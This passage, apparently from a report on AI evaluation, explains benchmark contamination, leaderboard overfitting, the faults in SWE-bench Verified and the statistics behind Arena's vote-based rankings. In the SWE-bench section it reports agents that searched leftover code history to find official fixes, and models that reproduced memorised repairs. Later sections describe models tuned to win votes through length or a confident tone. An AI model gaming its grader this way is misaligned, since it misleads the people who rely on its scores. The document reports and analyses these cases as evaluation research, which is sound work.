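Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small random differences give nothing away. Under the attack above, the error grows with √k on an ordinary leaderboard. With the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log k, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by about 1.3 instead of 10. This protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding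 of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. (Arena has its own version of this problem, with votes in place of test items.)

Real participants inflate scores much less than the attack does. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. Scores on the 3,600 public test items were close to those on 8,400 items the organisers had held back, and chance could explain the differences. One reason may be that a team that only checks whether its latest version is clearly better than its last does by hand what the Ladder does automatically.

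The best evidence on long-term reuse comes from ImageNet, which researchers had used to tune image-recognition programs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress was real. They collected 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and had crowd workers label them under the original instructions. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

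The order of the models hardly changed, though. Accuracy on the new test was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a model that had scored 75% got about 63%, and one that had scored 80% got about 69%. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. They should have lost more if tuning to the test had inflated the scores, since their developers had more years of results to learn from. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, and they almost exactly recovered the original scores by keeping only the easiest of the new images they had collected. A new test can therefore produce a large drop without any overfitting, which is why the difficulty checks on GSM1k are important.

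The ImageNet result is less reassuring for language models because ImageNet's competitors mostly learned from the same public training images. Developers of language models each collect their own data and seldom publish it, so contamination and practice can vary a good deal from one model to the next.

### Prompts, tools and attempts

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini's score came from a method that generated 32 worked answers to each question, and GPT-4's from a single answer after five example questions. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models gave single answers, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both generated 32. Google's technical report gave all four figures, but a reader who saw only the headline comparison would not have known that the winner depended on the method.

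Minor test settings also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard testing software cut some models off before they had finished reasoning, so they raised the limit on answer length from 256 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,000. They also used the same prompt for every model, and warn that their GSM8K scores may be lower than those from developers who chose the best prompt for their own model.

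Scores on agent tests also depend on the choice of tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If a model solved 400 of the 500 and failed all 16 of the omitted tasks, leaving them out would raise its score from 80% to 82.6%.

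Extra attempts can have a much larger effect. A model with an even chance of solving each task will score about 50% on one attempt. If a developer allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the same model will score about 97%. The five-attempt score is a fair measure for someone who can check answers easily, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

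### Faulty marking and the case of SWE-bench Verified

Marking errors usually lower scores, but they can also reward a model for knowing what the marker expects. SWE-bench Verified had both this problem and contamination. As in the original SWE-bench, its tasks are real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and the model doesn't see the tests its fix must pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

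Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair because their issue reports were vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of whether models can fix real software problems. GPT-4o solved about a third of the tasks at the time. By August 2025 the best score was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%.

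OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the task's issue report didn't mention. For example, one report asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests required work beyond what the report described. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two others.

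The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that did exactly what the reports asked, without guessing at hidden requirements, might have scored only about 84%. The best models were already close to that score.

Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI counted 31 of these for GPT-5.2, or 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best score had risen in six months. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django, the web software involved, had probably added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing SWE-bench. Either way, information about how programmers later changed the code helped it pass, and a real user with a new bug can't expect that help.

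OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some official repairs. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of a task and its repair from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the official repairs and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. But OpenAI published examples instead of a count for each model. The audit shows that all three had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores or which of them gained most.

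Agents could also exploit the benchmark's setup. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some copies of the projects still contained later changes to the code, and that a few agents had searched these changes and found the official fix. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the later changes.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same, because further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the top score, so OpenAI had some incentive to drop the benchmark, but anyone can check the examples of faulty tests it published. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

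OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would show whether the faulty tasks had affected the ranking.

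### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

If contamination raises one model's score by 6 points and another's by 5, both scores are badly inflated, but the gap between them is off by only 1 point. The ranking changes when contamination raises the weaker model's score more than the stronger model's, and the difference is larger than the true gap.

| Problem | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings | How to check |
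|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Large if some models saw more of the test | Write new questions of equal difficulty and compare the drops |
| Practice on the question type | Too high as a measure of broader ability | Often large | Change the format, or give every model the same practice |
| Choosing the best version | Usually a little too high | Mostly limited to close contests | Test the final version once on unused questions |
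| Prompts, tools and attempts | Higher or lower, depending on the setting | Large if developers use different settings | Run every model with the same settings |
| Faulty marking | Too low for correct answers, too high for exploits | Large if some models know what the marker expects | Have experts review passes and failures, then rescore on the sound items |

Most of the long-term rise in scores is still real progress. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from about a third of the tasks to four-fifths in under two years, and the 31 suspicious passes account for only a small part of that gain. The largest drop on GSM1k was also small compared with models' progress in arithmetic since 2021.

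Small leads deserve much less trust. In the saturation study, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored within 5 points of each other, so their order could easily depend on how much each had been trained on multiple-choice science questions.

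## How does Arena turn votes into a ranking, and how precise is it?

Arena has far more votes than any benchmark has questions, but each vote provides little information. It records only that one user preferred one model's answer to another's on one prompt. To rank hundreds of models from these votes, Arena assumes that each model has a single strength, and that the strengths of two models determine how often one beats the other.

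### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model puts this assumption into a formula. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, A should beat B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. The constants 10 and 400 come from chess ratings and only set the size of a point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,527 is meaningful only when compared with another model's score.

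The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.78 to 1, and these odds multiply. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C with odds of 3.16 to 1, or 76% of the time.

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 80 of 100. No scores fit all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat C only 69% of the time. The maximum likelihood scores put A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. They predict 64, 64 and 76 wins, each off by four, but they match every model's total number of wins.

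Arena originally used the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant and p is the winner's chance of winning based on the old ratings. If K is 32, beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points. Recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but less sense for a model that stays the same, because its rating then depends on the order of its battles.

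In the first months, Chiang and colleagues reduced the effect of battle order by shuffling the battles 1,000 times and combining the resulting ratings. That steadied the scores but made the estimated uncertainty too large. In December 2023 they switched to Bradley–Terry, which uses all battles at once and ignores their order. They reasoned that this suited Arena because it had the full history of battles in one place and most models don't change.

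Companies can change a model without changing its name, so Chiang and colleagues started to list dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152, which implies that the older one would win 57% of their battles. Arena had retired the March version at the end of June, so users had never compared it with newer models, and the users might have changed since then. Chiang and colleagues brought it back to check, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

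### Ties, weights and corrections

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If model A wins 40 battles against model B, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 55%, equivalent to a lead of 35 points. Excluding the ties would give a win rate of 57% and a lead of 50 points. A predicted win rate of 64% therefore includes half the ties as well as the wins.

The leaderboard can also leave out ties. In mid-November 2026, first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard were 29 points apart with ties included and 36 points apart without them. About a quarter of the leading models' votes were ties, based on the difference in vote counts between the two versions.

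How often each pair of models meets can also affect the scores. In the example with three models, suppose A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, with the same 80% result. The fit would lean towards that pair and put A 117 points above B, although nothing about A or B had changed. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the extra battles would only make the scores more precise. Since it isn't, Arena gives each battle a weight. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, write the rule as choosing the scores that maximise

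Σ (1/P) × log(predicted probability of the actual result)

where P is how often Arena draws that pair. The 1,000 battles then count for as much as 100, and A's lead over B goes back to 100 points.

The weights make the scores less precise because a few lucky wins in a rare pairing can shift the scores more. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that an improved version of the weighting, introduced in July 2025, widened the uncertainty around the scores and produced more ties in the ranking.

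Arena also discards some votes before it fits the ranking model. It limits the number of battles for the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to (under 4% of votes), and votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily.

Other problems call for an extra term in the formula. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May those votes have counted towards the leaderboard. They turned out to favour the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias, so that the fit estimates its average size and keeps it out of the models' scores. (Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works in the same way.)

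### Confidence intervals and rank spread

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score. For the week to 29 November 2026, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 ±10, based on 4,255 votes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503 ±3, based on 84,109.

These widths can be estimated from the number of votes, n. When a model wins about half its votes, the standard error of its win rate is 50/√n percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points. The standard error of its score is therefore roughly 347/√n, so halving an interval takes four times as many votes. For Carbon's 4,255 votes, the standard error is 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 (1.96 standard errors). The same calculation gives ±2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Arena's ±3 is slightly wider, probably because of the weights and because the opponents' scores are uncertain too.

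Arena used to estimate the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the scores each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same result with much less computing.

The interval covers only random variation in which votes came in. It would be just as narrow if every voter preferred long answers for bad reasons. It also treats votes from different months as interchangeable, but Claude Opus 4.6 has been on the leaderboard since February and Carbon only since late October, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that Arena's public is large and changing. Some of that change cancels out because the same person judges both answers in a battle, but a shift in taste towards one model's style does not.

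Arena uses the intervals to work out a rank spread, the range of ranks that a model might really deserve:

- Its best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.
- Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

In mid-November Carbon scored 1526 ±10, an interval of 1516 to 1536. No model's interval lay entirely above that, so Carbon's best possible rank was 1. Its worst was 3, because the intervals of Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder reached 1527 and 1517, both above Carbon's lower limit of 1516. The model in tenth place could have ranked anywhere from 4 to 21.

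Rank spreads are conservative. Suppose two models have intervals of ±5. Their intervals overlap whenever the scores are less than 10 points apart, but the margin of error for the difference is only √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A gap of 8 points would be significant even though the intervals overlap. Arena's rule for ties is even more conservative, because it counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Carbon's spread was 1 to 3 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 3 to 10, so they were tied at rank 3 even though their intervals were three points apart.

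Among the many pairs in a table of 427 models, a few will look different by luck, so some caution is sensible. But for comparing two particular models, the gap between their scores and the margin of error on that gap are a better guide.

### How many votes does it take to separate two models?

The number of votes needed to detect a difference between two models is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Under the standard formula, given by Lee (2026) in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 1.96/δ² votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and 2.63/δ² for a 90% chance.

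| Gap in Arena points | Win rate | Votes for an 80% chance | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| 15 | 52.2% | 4,200 | 5,600 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 | 1,270,000 |

These are votes in direct battles between the two models, not counting ties. Arena can also compare models through the opponents they share, but each model then needs about twice as many votes because both scores are uncertain. Separating two models 15 points apart this way would take around 8,400 decisive votes for each. Separating Carbon and Argon, which are seven points apart, would take nearly 39,000 each, about nine times as many votes as Carbon had received.

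Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. Most were easy to separate: in the median pair, one model won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to show it. But six pairs (17.6%) were closer than 60–40, and these typically needed about 500 votes. A developer who tries out a new version on 50 users and sees it win 56% of the votes would need about 730 votes to confirm a preference of that size. Lee's main advice is not to treat an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good, because often there were just too few votes.

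A 60–40 result corresponds to a gap of 70 Arena points. In late November 2026, the 30th-ranked model on the text leaderboard was only 45 points behind the leader, so every pair in the top 30 would count as close by Lee's standard. The 17.6% figure is therefore much too optimistic for comparing today's leading models.

Lee also proves that choosing prompts more cleverly can't help much when the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts. For small budgets, Lee recommends curated sets such as MT-Bench, a fixed list of prompts with grading guidelines, because models' win rates vary less across its prompts. The study's results provide little support for this advice. The median winner was 28.5 percentage points above an even split on MT-Bench and 32.1 points above it on Arena, and close pairs were slightly more common on MT-Bench (three of 15).

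### Do preference rankings saturate too?

In early September 2026, the top ten models on the text leaderboard were within 15 points of each other, from 1507 down to 1492, according to IT之家. With that gap, the first-place model would be expected to beat the tenth only 52% of the time. By the end of November, the range had widened to 26 points, from 1527 to 1501. The gap between first and ninth place was 43 points in a copy of Arena's table from 5 December 2025, 14 points in September and 25 in late November, so the leaders bunched together during the year and then partly spread out again.

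An Arena score has no fixed maximum, because a model that won every battle would keep rising. A preference ranking therefore can't saturate the way a test does when everybody scores 98%, but it can stagnate. It came close in September, when the gap between first and fifth place was 8 points, or 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. In late November the gap was 20 points, or 3.4 standard errors.

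New models caused the change. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1509 points. Gemini 4 Argon entered with 1525 four days later, and Carbon with 1528 at the end of October. A 16-point jump would have been very unlikely if voters could no longer notice improvements. Below the leaders, scores were still close together in late November, with places five to ten within 6 points of each other and all held by Anthropic models.

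One of those six was Claude Opus 4.6, at 1503 ±3, nine months after it joined the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the same company, was at 1502 ±8. On Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, which uses signals such as whether the task succeeded, Fable 5.2 led by more than 8 percentage points. So either whatever makes Fable 5.2 better at agent tasks doesn't affect text votes, or it does and something else that voters dislike cancels it out.

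The choice of prompts may limit how large a lead a model can have. If voters see no real difference between two good answers to 80% of everyday prompts and split evenly on those, a model that wins every vote on the other 20% will still have a win rate of only 60%, or a lead of 70 points. Harder tasks allow larger leads. On Arena's leaderboard for front-end web development, first and tenth place were 77 points apart in the same week, nearly three times the gap on the text leaderboard. Scores from the two leaderboards aren't comparable, but a 77-point gap means a 61% win rate on either.

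### Votes between near-copies

All of this assumes that one score per model is enough. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They expected it to fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same chatbot.

The reasoning comes from choice theory, the study of how people choose between options. Suppose a company fixes its chatbot's arithmetic and changes nothing else. On a budgeting question, the old and new versions write almost the same answer, but the old one gets the total wrong. Most voters who notice a difference will notice this one and choose the new version. When either version faces a very different model, the total is only one difference among many, and some voters will decide by tone or layout. The new version can therefore beat the old one by more than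 you would expect from their results against other models.

Mathematically, suppose an answer's appeal is the model's score plus random variation from prompt to prompt. If two related models do well and badly on the same prompts, much of that variation cancels when voters compare them, so the difference in their scores affects the votes more. If the two models' variations have correlation ρ, and unrelated models' variations are uncorrelated, the score gap is effectively multiplied by 1/√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.47 gives a multiplier of 1.37.

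Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models by how closely the two models were related before looking at any votes. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes. They then estimated a multiplier for each kind of pair.

| Kind of pair | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
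| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The clearest single case is Meta's Llama 3, which came in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger version won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive battles between the two, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. In Arena points, the real gap was about 105 and the implied gap about 73, a difference that chance can't explain with that many votes.

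The effect depends partly on how one counts ties. Voters call a tie in 44% of battles between versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19, and the other two fell to 1.10 and 1.06. The problem is therefore smaller in Arena's published scores than the original multipliers suggest. Newer data, 136,000 votes from 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these clearly differ from 1, but there were too few votes to be sure about each one separately.

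The models' answers provide some of the best evidence for the near-copy explanation. In the 2025 data, votes between two models were more decisive when their wording was more alike. After accounting for wording, knowing that the models were related added almost nothing to the prediction, though in the 2024 data it still helped. In both datasets, similar wording was a better predictor than similar meaning.

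Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard. On the 2024 votes, the corrected and original orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8, since 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. That is reassuring for a table of 129 models of very different quality. It is less reassuring for the current top ten, where a shift of 2 points could move a model up or down several places. (A correction based on similarity instead of family moved some models in the 2025 data by up to 21 points.)

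Developers have more reason to worry, because they often want to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly were enough to measure the new version's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents had an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were collected.

Choice theory also predicts that adding a near-copy of one option will draw people mostly from that option. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the town adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Half would still drive, and the two buses would share the rest. If each option had one fixed score, a third of commuters would use each. Arena's votes can't test this because users see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues gave sets of three answers to four AI judges. Adding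 a near-copy did take votes mostly from its twin, but the effect was small, about 2.5 percentage points starting from an even split. When they compared choices on the same prompt, it was smaller still and could have been zero.

### Voters who want different things

Bakshi and colleagues couldn't rule out another explanation for the decisive votes between related models. Voters may differ in taste, and related models tend to share the traits that voters disagree about. Such disagreement causes a separate problem for a single ranking, which Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate with six models, a to f.

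In a hypothetical example, six models are labeled a to f, from longest answers to shortest. Sixty percent of voters prefer long answers and rank the models from a to f, while the other 40% prefer short answers and rank them in reverse. The model with the longer answer therefore wins 60% of the votes in any battle. With all pairs weighted equally, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f, with about 120 points between first and last. It predicts that a beats b 53% of the time and beats f 66% of the time, but the true figure is 60% in both cases.

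The bigger problem is that the ranking is misleading for many users. Someone who tries the top three models to find a good one will try a, b and c. For 40% of the population, those are the three worst models, and the one they like best is ranked last.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with ten equal groups of voters, in which every pair of models gets the same 60–40 result as before, and the Arena scores are therefore identical. But in this population everybody's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everyone. To tell the two populations apart, one would have to know which preferences belong to the same person, and a list of single votes doesn't show that.

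Haghtalab and colleagues judge rankings by a standard called local stability. The top k models are stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of them. In the example with two groups, the top three are unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three.

They then looked for instability in a simulation based on Arena data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models, ranked them separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated artificial voters whose tastes clustered around those rankings. When the voters in each cluster mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking had an unstable top four and top five. With more variety inside the clusters, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variety, no top k was unstable.

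This is fairly weak evidence against Arena's method. The failures affected one or two cut-offs, and the voters were simulated. The clusters also represent kinds of prompts rather than the kinds of people the argument is about, so a user who asks for code and then a poem would count as two voters. Arena publishes separate rankings for categories such as coding, which helps users who know what they need. It helps less with differences in taste, because there is no category for people who like short answers.

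The alternative ranking method that Haghtalab and colleagues propose stayed stable in all their simulations, but they proved a much weaker guarantee. The proof shows only that the share of users dissatisfied with the top k models will be at most about 64/k, which is more than 100% for any k below 64. The method also needs several votes from each user and must choose which models to show based on that user's earlier votes. Arena's existing records can't supply this, so Arena would have to change how it runs battles to test the method.

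## What do voters reward besides correctness?

If voters sometimes pick the worse answer at random, the models' Arena scores move closer together but their order stays the same. The order changes when voters consistently favour something that some models do more than others, such as writing long answers.

### Do voters agree with experts?

The main evidence that the votes are reliable comes from an experiment by Chiang and colleagues. They took random samples of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

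Arena's voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the weaker model. The two experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer. Voters agreed with the experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other, mostly because voters overlooked factual errors.

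These figures make individual votes look more reliable than they are. GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama, it won 81.2% according to voters and 89.4% according to the first expert. Two judges who favoured it at those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The voters and that expert agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other three comparisons between voters and experts, agreement was 5 to 12 points above chance.

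The experiment is better evidence that voters as a group can pick the stronger model, which they did in both pairings. A ranking needs only that, but these models were far apart in strength. Based on the votes, GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama was equivalent to about 250 Arena points, and the experts' verdicts imply 330 to 370. Today's leading models are much closer together, so a much smaller bias could change their order.

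### How much does accuracy count?

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how voters trade accuracy against other qualities in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used about 128,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how votes depend on those scores, 13 features of the writing, and which models wrote the answers.

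The table gives the model's predictions for a user with average tastes and an average prompt, when two answers differ in only one respect and the user doesn't reject both.

| Advantage of the first answer | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Includes a table | 54% |

Accuracy has the largest effect of anything in the model, but mainly because voters reject bad answers. Once an answer is mostly right, extra length helps it more than fixing the remaining errors. (One standard deviation is a lot of extra length, though. Given the spread of lengths in the sample, it makes an answer roughly three times as long.)

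The AI judge's mistakes probably make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. When a second AI judge scored a sample of the answers, the two judges put an estimated 81% in the same broad band (low, middle or high), and they often disagreed about the middling ones. Random errors in the judge's scores don't affect how people vote, so they weaken the apparent link between accuracy and votes.

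Voters also differ in what they like. The model predicts that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. It also implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers wrong answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. Fradkin and colleagues treated every battle as independent, so they can't distinguish a user who never cares about accuracy from one who didn't care about it in a particular battle.

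To see how much these tastes matter, they simulated a service that knows each user's preferences and picks the best of ten models' answers. Its picks were predicted to beat the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the group, 65% of the time. Yet the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of seven benchmarks, compared with 70 for Gemini. Some of the advantage comes from having ten answers to choose from, since picking among ten Gemini answers would give roughly two thirds of the gain in user satisfaction.

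### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, tied Claude 3.5 Sonnet for sixth place on Arena, though many users thought Claude was much better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined published battles between the two and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

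LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to separate the effect of such habits from the quality of the content. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the two models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature (length, or the number of lists, headers or bold phrases), and each γ is the weight voters give to that difference. The fit estimates the strengths and weights together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

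The style differences are relative. For length, z starts as (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B), which LMSYS then rescales. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap produces a difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling puts each difference in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time between equally strong models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain them.

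The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that their style had raised their rankings. The first-placed model kept its rank, so style alone doesn't explain why it ranked first.

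By late August 2025, style control was evidently the default for ordinary chat, because Arena's changelog announced an exception for the search leaderboard, where style had different effects. Current text rankings therefore already adjust for style.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added tone and emoji to an earlier analysis. It used a Google model to sort answers into five tones, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

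These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also have been longer or come from better models. In the full regression, the largest weight on any tone was 0.043, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight on emoji was slightly below zero, so emoji did not help an answer once the regression accounted for tone and formatting. The adjustment still raised the rank of Claude 3.7 and lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model. Willison (2025) quotes Arena describing the Llama 4 model as customised for human preference.

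### Can style be separated from substance?

Style control can remove real quality along with padding. Suppose a user asks which of three mortgage offers is cheapest. One answer names an offer, and the other works out the total cost of all three. The second answer is longer and more useful, but the regression measures only its length and attributes part of the win to style. A model that regularly gives answers like the second will then get a lower score than it deserves.

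Giving each model its own strength term in the regression reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. A model that always writes at length can't by itself make length look valuable, because the regression can attribute its wins to the model's strength. The weight on length comes mainly from battles in which models write more or less than usual. But a model may write more than usual because it has shown its working, and the regression can't distinguish that from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving step-by-step reasoning as an example, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

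Fradkin and colleagues compared answers with equal accuracy scores and still found that voters clearly preferred longer ones, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the preference. However, the scores don't measure whether an answer is complete or well explained, and both are good reasons to prefer a longer one.

The adjustment also gives style the same weight in every battle. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the advantage of a longer answer rises from 60% to 66% on some kinds of prompts. *VisionArena*, a study of 230,000 conversations about images, reports that style heavily influences votes on open-ended tasks such as captions and jokes, and that models tuned for style do especially well on them. Because the weight is an average, the adjustment corrects too much on some prompts and too little on others.

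The regression adjusts only for the features on its list, which in the 2024 version didn't include tables, links, flattery or a confident tone. A developer who trained a model to use more of these could still gain votes, and the gain would raise the model's estimated strength.

### Errors that voters miss

A confident tone is a particular problem because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers, so asking voters to look for mistakes would not fully solve the problem.

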